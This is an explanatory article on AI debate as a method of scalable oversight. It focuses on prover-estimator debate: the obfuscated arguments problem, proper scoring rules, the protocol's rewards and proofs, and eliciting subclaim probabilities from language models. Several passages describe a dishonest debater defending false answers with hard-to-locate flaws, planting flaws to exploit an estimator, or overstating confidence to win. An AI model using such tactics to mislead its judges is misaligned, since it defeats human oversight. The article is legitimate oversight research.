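# Eliciting calibrated probabilities for subclaims in language-model debate

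## Debate, subclaims and what calibration means

In AI debate, two AI systems argue over an answer so that a weaker judge, usually a person, can decide whether it is right. AI safety researchers study it as a way to supervise systems whose work people can no longer check directly, a problem they call scalable oversight. In some versions, one system breaks its answer into smaller supporting statements, or subclaims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true, so the quality of the debate is limited by the quality of those estimates.

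### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so training both agents to win gives each an incentive to expose whatever is false in the other's case. The judge therefore gets help from a critic as strong as the system being judged.

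Debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question. In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument to a statement she can assess, without having to consider everything about the two places. The full tree of points and counterpoints may be far too large to read, but a single path through it, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole tree.

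In each round of recursive debate, a debater replaces a claim with several subclaims that together support it, and the debate continues on just one of them, until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with counting primes. Alice states how many primes are below some large number $x$ and how many are below $x/2$. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves must also be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats. If $x$ has 1,000 binary digits, about 1,000 rounds narrow the dispute to a single integer, and the judge only has to test whether that integer is prime. Checking every number in the range would take around $2^{1000}$ tests.

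The same pattern works in ordinary language. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system submits a large change to a codebase. A second system, acting as reviewer, says that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step that calls an outside library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of that library is installed, which a person can look up without having read the code.

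The theory behind debate is more developed than the experimental evidence. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), experiments to that date had shown that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but this gain had not carried over to set-ups where the debaters had little or no such advantage.

A different line of research is called multi-agent debate. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own to try to reach a better joint answer. No model has an adversarial goal, and there is usually no judge. Some papers also use the name for the adversarial procedure. If models solve more arithmetic problems correctly after reading one another's answers, that is not evidence that a judge could catch one of them lying.

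### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. Irving and colleagues could assume this because their theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they had run debates between people on physics questions, with human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In this situation, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can say where the error is.

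In the standard illustration, which comes from cryptography, $x$ is the product of two large secret primes. A fast procedure, the Miller–Rabin test, shows that $x$ is composite, so both debaters can be confident that it has factors, but no known efficient method finds them. Alice nevertheless claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into $q$ intervals and asserts that each one contains no factor of $x$. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that at most two of these assertions are false. Bob must now choose an interval to dispute, but to choose well he would have to factor $x$, which he cannot do. If he picks an interval that contains no factor, Alice divides it into $q$ smaller ones and continues. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, and the strategy is easy to carry out because she doesn't need to know.

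Barnes and Christiano, who used a version with only two intervals, did not think this case would defeat a real debate. An honest debater could probably persuade a judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality, and that failing to find the factor therefore proves little. Their physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest arguments.

They also gave a general recipe, which is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement $F$. She picks another statement $A$ that has an even chance of being true, and claims both that $A$ holds and that $A$ implies $F$. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the implication fails if $A$ is true and the first claim fails if $A$ is false. She then defends each claim in the same way, using new statements of uncertain truth. This gives four claims, one of which is false, and each has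 a 1/4 chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

The judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step survives inspection. An honest argument on a hard question can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of the tree for one honest argument and already had around 30 statements. The widest disagreement between the debaters over any final statement was roughly 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

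### Asking for a probability instead of the flaw

One response is to give up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, and the amount of human judgement needed stays constant however long the task is. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For many questions that text would be impossibly long, and claims were split to avoid writing it.

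Another response is to ask Bob for probabilities instead of requiring him to point at the flaw, as the old rules do. Under those rules, if Bob can only guess, he picks the bad subclaim with probability $1/q$ in each round and follows the flaw through all $d$ rounds with probability $1/q^d$. With ten subclaims and three rounds, he succeeds in one debate in a thousand, which is far too rare to train on. But Bob knows that a flaw exists and that he has no idea where, and he can express this by giving each subclaim a probability of $1/q$ of being the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues base prover-estimator debate (2025) on this observation. The prover (Alice) breaks up the answer and chooses which subclaim to pursue, and the estimator (Bob) only supplies probabilities.

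Suppose for simplicity that one of the ten intervals contains a factor. Bob assigns a probability of 0.9 to each statement "there is no factor here", and Alice has to pick one and argue that his number is wrong. She will almost certainly pick an empty interval, where the right number was 1 and Bob was off by 0.1. If she divides that interval and does the same again, he is off by about 0.01. When her reward is proportional to his error, obfuscation gets her almost no reward, and she, rather than Bob, has to locate the factor.

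The change also makes an honest argument with many delicate steps collapse if Bob slightly doubts each one, so the protocol favours arguments that tolerate small errors. Recursive debate can also exploit this tolerance without estimating how likely subclaims are to be true. For the same class of problems, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which Bob never judges whether a subclaim is true. He draws one at random, with odds that reflect how much the conclusion depends on it, and he may reject outright any argument that a few wrong subclaims could overturn too easily.

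### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

Once we know which subclaims were true, we can judge an estimator's probabilities on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies. If they match, about 80% of the claims given 0.8 are true. Discrimination is how well the numbers separate true claims from false ones, whatever their scale. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the fraction of all possible pairs of one true and one false claim in which the true claim got the higher number, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

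The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. One sorts the claims into bins by stated probability, takes in each bin the gap between the average stated probability and the share of claims that were true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of claims, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average probability in the bin and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that turned out true. The figure depends on how one draws the bins and is noisy when they contain few claims. In a bin of ten independent claims, each with a 0.8 chance of being true, the observed share has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so even a perfectly calibrated estimator will usually show some error.

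The Brier score measures both qualities together. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always assigns 0.5 scores 0.25. The table below applies the measures to four invented estimators that assign probabilities to the same ten claims, six of which are true. Each distinct probability forms its own bin.

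| Estimator | Probabilities given | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.6 for every claim | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Graded | 0.8 for five claims (four true), 0.4 for the other five (two true) | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Sharp | 0.9 for the true claims, 0.1 for the false ones | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Inflated | 0.99 for the true claims, 0.90 for the false ones | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

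The flat estimator is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one claim from another. The sharp estimator has a larger calibration error, because all the claims it rates at 0.9 are true and all those it rates at 0.1 are false, but it is preferable because it separates true claims from false ones. The inflated estimator ranks the claims correctly but still does worse than a constant 0.5 because its probabilities for false claims are far too high. A simple rescaling would fix this, but no rescaling can help the flat estimator distinguish between claims.

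When claims are grouped by the exact probability they received, the Brier score equals the average squared calibration gap, minus the average squared difference between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, plus a constant that depends only on the overall share (0.24 when 60% of claims are true). The graded estimator therefore scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20, and the sharp one scores 0.01 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.01.

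The Brier score has a further property that matters once there are rewards at stake. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that an estimator gets its best expected score by reporting what it really believes. Suppose it believes a claim with probability $p$ and reports $r$. Its expected score is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The estimator's report doesn't affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when $r = p$, so reporting $p$ minimizes the expected penalty. Many plausible rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, an estimator that assigned a claim a probability of 0.6 would do best to report 1.

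Barnes and Christiano ran into a version of this when designing their debates. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98%, the dishonest one says 99.99%, and the judge favours whoever turns out closer. The dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100, so training debaters to win would teach them to overstate. To fix this, Barnes and Christiano had debaters maximise their expected score under a proper scoring rule. They chose a logarithmic rule, which penalises overstatement near the extremes more heavily than the Brier score does. In this example, overstatement raises the expected Brier penalty from 0.0196 to about 0.0200, which would hardly be noticeable in training, but it raises the expected logarithmic penalty (with natural logarithms) from about 0.10 to 0.18.

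How much discrimination Bob needs depends on what Alice knows. For the ten intervals, he gives every claim a probability of 0.9, which is as flat as the first row of the table. This is enough because Alice can't tell the intervals apart either. If she could, she would steer the debate to the claims where his probabilities were furthest off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require probabilities that Alice, on average, cannot distinguish from the truth, which is a stronger requirement than calibration over the whole set of claims.

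When a language model takes Bob's place, we need a way to get the probability from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two practical sources. The first is a token probability, which is the probability that the model gives to a particular next token (a word or piece of a word), here "true" or "false" as its verdict on a subclaim. The second is a sampled frequency, which is the share of repeated generations that reach a particular verdict or answer. Researchers also use stated confidence, a probability that the model writes out as a number or in words.

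## Prover-estimator debate, a protocol built on probabilities for subclaims

In prover-estimator debate, Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to every claim, and Alice, the prover, earns a reward when she correctly says that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the protocol in June 2025, and their July 2026 revision corrects the main theorem and changes the rewards. The guarantees are theorems about idealised debaters, not measurements of language models.

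### The rules

A debate begins with a yes-or-no question. Alice answers it, and Bob states his probability that the answer is yes. They then work down through $d$ levels of subclaims. At each level one claim is in dispute, and Bob has already put a probability on it. The level has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
2. Alice offers $q$ subclaims. A rule that both debaters know in advance determines the disputed claim from them, for example "true if all the subclaims are true" or "true if most of them are".
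3. Bob gives a probability distribution over the truth values of the subclaims. He can go through them in order and let each probability depend on whether the earlier subclaims were true.
4. A random number generator that neither debater controls draws a truth value for every subclaim from Bob's distribution, and the rule turns these into a truth value for the disputed claim.
5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the disputed claim at the next level, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

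After the last level, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, and a human judges the remaining claim directly.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' code-review example, Alice must supply good test coverage along with her code. Bob may doubt that any single test proves much but still conclude from the tests together that the code probably works.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The sizes of the rewards depend on the stability of the argument, $\rho$, which is the largest factor by which errors in the subclaims can grow on their way to the claim above. Levels count down from $d$ to 1, and the human verdict is level 0. Alice receives an opening reward, then one reward at each level, then one for the verdict:

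$$r_{\text{open}} = \frac{[\hat z = a]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} \qquad\quad r_k = \frac{s_k\,(v_k - p_k)}{\rho^{\,k}} \qquad\quad r_0 = s_0\,(o - p_0)$$

In the opening reward, $a$ is Alice's answer and $\hat z$ is a random draw from Bob's first probability. The bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. In the other two rewards, $p_k$ is Bob's probability for the disputed claim, and $s_k$ is $+1$ if Alice called that probability too low, $-1$ if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. $v_k$ is the truth value from step 4, and $o$ is the human verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. The paper's boxed summary of the protocol omits the opening reward from the final sum, but the proofs include it. Without it, an honest Alice facing an honest Bob would earn nothing.

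The later rewards are bets. Suppose a claim has probability $\pi$ of being true, given everything Alice knows, and Bob estimates it at $p$. She gains $\pi - p$ on average by calling his estimate too low, and $p - \pi$ by calling it too high. If $p = \pi$, she gains nothing on average either way, however uncertain the claim is. Bob therefore loses reward only for errors whose direction Alice can predict.

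The rewards at levels $d$ to 1 test whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other, because $v_k$ is on average the probability that his new numbers imply for the claim he has already rated. These rewards don't use human judgement of the claims. Only the final verdict tests his probabilities against anything outside the debate. It has a weight of 1, and each step up from it divides the weight by $\rho$.

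As a further safeguard, Alice has to produce the evidence for the last claim without seeing the rest of the debate. Otherwise she could invent evidence to suit the path the debate had taken, and her answers on different paths might contradict one another. With this restriction, all the evidence she could produce belongs to a single fixed argument.

### A true claim that the estimator doubts

Suppose Alice correctly claims that a change to a program works. The change works only if four functions are correct, so she offers one subclaim for each function. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most $4\varepsilon$, so the argument has stability 4. With one level of subclaims, the weights are 1/16 for the opening reward, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the human verdict.

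An honest Bob gives the main claim a probability of 1. The opening draw then always agrees with Alice's answer, she collects 1/16, and nothing is left to bet on.

Now suppose Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0.4. The draw agrees with Alice only 40% of the time, and her expected opening reward falls to 0.025. She says 0.4 is too low. If Bob then corrects himself by giving each of the four functions a probability of 1, the draws always make the main claim true, and Alice receives $\tfrac14(1 - 0.4) = 0.15$ for the inconsistency, which brings her total to 0.175.

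Bob can avoid the inconsistency by spreading his doubt over the subclaims. He could say that at most one function is faulty, with a probability of 0.15 for each. The main claim then has probability $1 - 4 \times 0.15 = 0.4$, as he said before, and Alice earns nothing at this level. But Bob now gives each function only a 0.85 probability of being correct. Alice picks one and says this probability is too low. The human confirms that the function is correct, and Alice earns $1 - 0.85 = 0.15$, which again brings her to 0.175. Correcting himself partway doesn't help Bob either.

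| Bob's probability for the main claim | For each function | Opening reward | Consistency reward | Verdict reward | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.175 |

Bob stays consistent with the smallest penalty by spreading his doubt so that no two faults can occur together. If he treated the four functions as independent, he would need to give each a probability of about 0.795 to keep the main claim at 0.4, and his penalty from the verdict would be about 0.205.

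The weights produce this result at any depth. When Bob is wrong by $e$ about the main claim, he gains $e/\rho^{d+1}$ on the opening reward and later loses at least $e/\rho^{d}$, which is $\rho$ times as much. He can move an error to the subclaims, but stability limits how much the error can shrink, and the next level's weight is larger by the same factor. In the example, he gains 0.0375 and loses 0.15.

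This is the argument for completeness, the guarantee that an honest prover can win. For every question on which the argument has stability $\rho$ and Alice can correctly answer all her own subclaims, she can expect a payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any Bob, no matter how much computing power he has. Her strategy in the proof is simple. She always bets in the direction of the truth, and she takes the debate to the subclaim on which Bob's probability is furthest off.

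### A flaw that neither debater can find

The same rules have to deny a reward to a prover whose answer is wrong, which is hard when the argument is obfuscated. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare obfuscated arguments to a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the programmer may know no better than the reviewer where they are.

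Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One subclaim is false, and both debaters can only guess which. Bob knows that the main claim is false and gives it a probability of 0, so Alice gets no opening reward for defending it. She objects that 0 is too low. Bob replies that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives every subclaim a probability of 0.9. Every draw from this distribution contains one false subclaim, so the main claim always comes out false. This agrees with Bob's estimate of 0, so Alice earns no reward for inconsistency in his probabilities.

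She must now pick a subclaim. If she calls its 0.9 too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the other:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

If she calls it too high, she gets the same two amounts with the signs reversed, so she again expects zero, even with another level of obfuscation.

These are averages over many debates. In a single debate Alice will usually come out slightly ahead and occasionally lose heavily, so one result is only weak evidence of whether she was honest.

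Bob also has to account for how the subclaims depend on one another. If he gave each of the ten a probability of 0.9 and treated them as independent, all ten would be true in about 35% of draws ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). Alice, who said that his 0 was too low, would be rewarded for the inconsistency. The rules let Bob avoid this by making each probability depend on the truth values of the earlier subclaims. He can give 0.9 for the first subclaim, 8/9 for the second if the first was true, and so on, down to 0 for the tenth if the other nine were all true.

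The result depends on Alice not knowing more than Bob. Suppose she can tell which five of the ten subclaims include the false one. She can then pick any of the other five, which are all true, say Bob's 0.9 is too low, and gain 0.1 each time. If she planted the flaw and remembers where it is, she can pick that subclaim, say 0.9 is too high, and gain 0.9. She would then gain more than 14 times what an honest Alice earned from an honest Bob in the example of the four functions, for exposing a flaw in her own argument for a false answer.

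When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about a flaw that only Alice can find, Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have access to the same heuristics. He suggested that in practice they could be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob could read Alice's reasoning or her context. He did not expect the guarantee to hold if Alice were a much stronger model, and said the protocol needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" condition.

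### Why average calibration is not enough

A prover can gain against Bob even if he is well calibrated. Suppose he gives 0.7 to a large set of claims. Half are of a type that is true 90% of the time, and half are of a type that is true 50% of the time. Overall, 70% of the claims are true, so he is perfectly calibrated. But a prover who can recognise the two types can say his probability is too low for the first type and too high for the second, and at full weight she gains an average of 0.2 per claim. If she recognises the type correctly only 60% of the time, she still gains an average of 0.04.

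Alice also chooses which subclaims the debate pursues. Suppose Bob's probabilities are exactly right for 95% of claims and off by 0.5 for the other 5%. His average error is 0.025, which would look excellent on a benchmark. But if Alice offers ten unrelated subclaims, the chance that Bob misjudges at least one is about 40%. If she can recognise such a claim and the direction of his error, she can take the debate to that claim, and her expected gain from the verdict is about 0.20, eight times Bob's average error. She also writes the subclaims, so she can learn to write ones that Bob estimates badly, which would bring her gain close to 0.5. A test on a fixed set of claims can therefore make an estimator look much safer than it would be against a prover trained to beat it.

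The soundness proof uses a stronger requirement than calibration, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). Replace the true answers to the subclaims with random draws from Bob's probabilities. If nothing Alice can compute tells the two apart on average, Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth for her. To make this exact, let $g(x)$ stand for the true answers in situation $x$, let $h(x)$ be Bob's distribution, and let $f$ be any test from the set that Alice can carry out, with results between $-1$ and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable up to $\delta$ if, for every such test,

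$$\Bigl|\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;z \sim g(x)}\, f(x, z, h(x)) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;z \sim h(x)}\, f(x, z, h(x))\;\Bigr| < \delta$$

The average is over the questions and subclaims that come up in the debates. Any betting strategy is such a test. In the example with the two types of claim, let $f$ be $+z$ for claims of the first type and $-z$ for claims of the second, where $z$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 otherwise. Then $f$ averages $0.45 - 0.25 = 0.2$ with the true answers and 0 with draws from Bob's 0.7. The 0.2 difference is what Alice earns by betting. If none of her tests can reach a difference of $\delta$, no bet of this kind can earn her $\delta$ on average.

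Ordinary calibration is a weaker form of indistinguishability. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes measures of calibration as measures of how easily certain tests can tell the real world from the one the forecasts describe. Multicalibration lies between plain calibration and full indistinguishability. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains that it requires predictions to look calibrated within many subgroups at once. The subgroups that matter for Bob are those Alice can recognise. If she can tell the two types of claim apart, he has to say 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other; otherwise, 0.7 for all of them is good enough, even though someone better informed could improve on it.

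### Soundness, and an estimator that no one can compute directly

Soundness is the guarantee against a dishonest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff below

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as one likes, at the price of a larger Bob. Indistinguishability limits what Alice can gain from betting, at every level and at the final verdict, and all those gains together make up $\eta$. What remains is the opening reward, which she earns about as often as she is right. With one level and stability 4, a prover who answers 60% of questions correctly gets at most $0.0375 + \eta$, and a prover who is always wrong gets at most $\eta$. Completeness promises an honest prover 0.0625. The soundness bound holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable or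 contain subclaims that no one can answer.

Together the two results imply that Alice's answers are wrong on fewer than 5% of questions if each of the conditions for completeness holds on 99% of questions and both $\eta$ and the remaining imperfection of training are below 1% of the honest payoff. If the argument is stable, the payoff gap between honesty and lying is also large enough to learn from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal requires on the order of $\rho^d$ debates. With three levels and stability 4, that is 64 debates, compared with a thousand under the old rules when Bob guessed and there were ten subclaims.

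The proof that a suitable Bob exists fixes Alice's strategy and improves Bob in steps. At first he gives the same probability to every combination of truth values. If a test within Alice's abilities gives average results that differ by at least $\delta$ between the true answers and draws from Bob's distribution, Bob's probabilities move slightly to shrink the difference. This repeats until no such test exists. With the two types of claim, Bob would start at 0.5 for both. A test would show that the first type is true more often than he says, so his probability for it would climb towards 0.9, while the other would stay at 0.5. A standard result about this method, online gradient descent, limits the number of corrections to the order of $2^q/\delta^2$.

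Finding each correction requires the true answers to the subclaims, which for hard subclaims are available only with exponential computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the algorithm "cannot be run". The finished Bob doesn't need the true answers, because he stores the corrections and applies them to each new set of subclaims, consulting a copy of Alice's strategy when a correction calls for it. The proof therefore shows that a fairly small estimator exists but gives no practical way to find it. Training would have to find one from rewards alone. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* was the first paper to attempt this from end to end.

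The bound on Bob's size can still be large. It contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims, because Bob has to write out a probability for every combination of truth values. For ten subclaims, that factor is above a billion, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat $q$ as a constant that doesn't grow with the problem. The bound also grows with $1/\eta^2$, and $\eta$ must be much smaller than the honest payoff. With stability 4 and five levels, that payoff is 1/4,096, so $1/\eta^2$ is more than 16 million. These are upper bounds from one construction, and a trained network might work at a much smaller size.

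The construction starts by fixing Alice's strategy, so a Bob who works against one strategy may fail against another. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a Bob who has adapted to her current strategy. Li and colleagues consider Bob's dependence on Alice's strategy a weakness. In their protocol, Bob's honest strategy is the same whatever Alice does, which they expect to make training more stable, and it works on each individual question. Prover-estimator debate is sound only on average over questions, so it can leave a small set of questions on which Alice benefits from lying.

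The first version of the protocol also drew objections from readers of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Beth Barnes, who had helped identify the obfuscated arguments problem, admired the formal work but didn't think it solved her original examples. She thought the difficulty had always been telling a certain kind of honest argument from a dishonest one that looks the same, and that a protocol can be sound without doing this if it ignores every argument that might be obfuscated. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions down.

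Charlie Steiner asked what happens if human judges have a consistent bias, for instance against any claim with a negative tone. Alice could then steer the debate to subclaims where the human verdict conflicts with the human view of the larger claim. Bob would lose either for contradicting the human at the end or for contradicting himself earlier. Irving replied that such a bias can cause errors even without a debate, since checking every subclaim would rely on the same human judgements. He thought protocols might be able to resist some kinds of systematic error, but called systematic error a big issue that needed more work.

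### Getting the numbers from a language model

The theory treats Bob as a function that returns probabilities. In an appendix of practical advice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend two sources for getting these probabilities from a language model, repeated samples and answer-token probabilities.

The appendix describes one procedure in slightly more detail. A model in Alice's role writes an argument. That model and its opponent then read the argument step by step, and at each step the experimenter prompts them to say whether the claim seemed true. The experimenter compares the two models' token probabilities for each claim. The appendix reports no experiment with this procedure or with repeated sampling.

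The comparison is relevant to the condition Irving described. If Alice's model gives a step 0.6 and Bob's gives it 0.95, Alice may know something about that step that Bob has missed, and in a debate she could bet on it. Agreement is harder to interpret. The numbers may match because neither model can see anything wrong, which is all that soundness requires, or because Alice's answer token doesn't reflect everything she could use when choosing where to take the debate.

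Reading step by step also doesn't automatically give Bob the joint distribution that the rules require. If exactly one of ten steps is false, a model asked about each step separately could reasonably give each a probability of 0.9, but you couldn't tell from those ten numbers that one step must be false. An experimenter could come closer to a joint distribution by including assumed verdicts on the earlier steps in each prompt. The last prompt would then ask for the probability of the tenth step assuming the first nine are true, which in this example should be 0.

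## How errors in subclaim estimates reach the main claim

In the factoring example, Bob gave each of ten subclaims a probability of 0.9, but the claim that required all ten had a probability of 0. If he had treated the subclaims as independent, he would have given that claim about 0.35. If the subclaims were either all true or all false, perhaps because they relied on the same measurement, the claim's probability would be 0.9.

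So ten separate probabilities don't fix the answer. When a claim needs all $q$ of its subclaims and Bob doubts each one by $\varepsilon$, they only confine it to a range:

$$\max(0,\; 1 - q\varepsilon) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; 1 - \varepsilon$$

The main claim's probability is at the bottom of the range when no two subclaims are ever false at once, and at the top when they are always false together. With ten subclaims and a doubt of 0.001 about each, the range is only 0.990 to 0.999, so dependence between the subclaims hardly matters. It matters a great deal when the doubts add up to nearly 1, as they do in an obfuscated argument.

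This is why prover-estimator debate requires Bob to give a joint distribution, which for ten subclaims covers $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of truth values. Asking a language model for each probability separately would be impractical, but there are two easier ways to elicit the distribution.

### Eliciting a joint distribution

One way to estimate the probability of a combination of verdicts is to ask about each subclaim in turn, with assumed verdicts on the earlier ones in the prompt, and multiply the probabilities along the path. For ten subclaims, covering every combination would take 1,023 prompts, but the protocol uses only a single random draw of truth values at each level, which takes ten. Ten prompts also give the probability of the main claim if all the subclaims must hold, because only the all-true path counts. A majority rule takes more prompts because many paths lead to the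 same outcome. Drawing 100 paths and counting outcomes takes 1,000 prompts and still leaves a standard error of about 0.05 on a probability near 0.35.

Errors compound when the subclaim probabilities are multiplied. If the model answers 0.92 for each of ten subclaims and the right answer is 0.90, the product is 0.43 instead of 0.35. The model must also take each assumption into account, so that supposing step three is wrong changes its estimate for step seven where it should. A model whose answers are inconsistent may also give a different joint distribution if the experimenter reorders the subclaims.

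The other way is to ask for true-or-false verdicts on all ten subclaims in one response, and to repeat the prompt many times, say a hundred. The share of responses in which every verdict is "true" estimates the probability of the main claim. The experimenter doesn't have to ask how the subclaims depend on each other, because the responses will show which verdicts tend to occur together. But this method can miss rare combinations of verdicts. A combination with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a hundred responses.

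This method also needs the model's responses to vary in the right way. In the factoring example, the model would have to mark different intervals as the false one in different responses. If it marks the fourth interval every time, the estimated probability will be 0 for the fourth and 1 for all the others, however many samples are taken, and Alice can bet against any of these numbers.

### Stability

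Any distribution Bob produces will contain errors, and an argument's stability limits how large an error they can cause in the main claim's probability. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever Bob's marginal probabilities for the subclaims are all within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the probability they imply for the main claim is within $\rho\varepsilon$ of the truth, however his errors depend on one another. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall probability, averaged over everything that might be true of the other subclaims.

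Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that holds if most of the published studies on a question support it. Suppose there are 60 studies and Alice says, correctly, that 40 of them are sound and favourable. The claim fails only if at least ten of those 40 are faulty. If Bob gives each of them a probability $\varepsilon$ of being faulty, he expects $40\varepsilon$ faulty studies. Since failure takes at least ten, he can give it a probability of at most $40\varepsilon/10 = 4\varepsilon$, so the stability is 4. Bob reaches this limit if he believes that faults come in batches of exactly ten.

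A proof whose $q$ steps must all hold is far more fragile. It works like the program change that needed four correct functions, so its stability is $q$.

If the doubt about each study is 0.05, the claim about the literature has at most a 0.2 probability of failing. If the faults were also independent, it would be about 1 in 50,000. With the same doubt about each step of a 20-step proof, Bob can consistently hold that the proof is certain to fail. Stability also depends on the margin. If Alice says only 50 of 99 studies support her, one faulty study overturns the majority, and the stability rises to 50.

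The same reasoning works for any rule that links subclaims to a claim. Give each subclaim a weight $t_i \ge 0$, such that every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the outcome has a total weight of at least 1. The stability is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

$$\rho \;=\; \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every outcome-changing set } S$$

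In the first example, each of the 40 favourable studies has a weight of 1/10, and in the proof, each step has a weight of 1. If Bob's errors are at most $\varepsilon$, the subclaims he gets wrong in a random draw have an average total weight of at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Any draw that gets the main claim wrong contains errors with a total weight of at least 1, so the probability of such a draw is at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Complexity theorists call $\rho$ fractional block sensitivity, and Li and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to the stability that prover-estimator debate requires.

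The factors multiply across levels, so with three levels and stability 4, an error at the bottom can grow 64-fold. Bob's estimates at the bottom must therefore be within about 0.0016 of the truth to keep the error at the top below 0.1. Even checking this accuracy is laborious, because assigning 0.9984 to every claim implies an average of only one false claim in 625.

### What went wrong in the 2025 theorem

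The first version of the protocol defined stability through conditional probabilities. If each of Bob's numbers was off by at most $\varepsilon$ given every possible combination of truth values for the earlier subclaims, the resulting error in the main claim had to be only half as large. A majority over many studies can meet this requirement because each study has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being faulty, regardless of which earlier studies were faulty, which rules out batches of faults.

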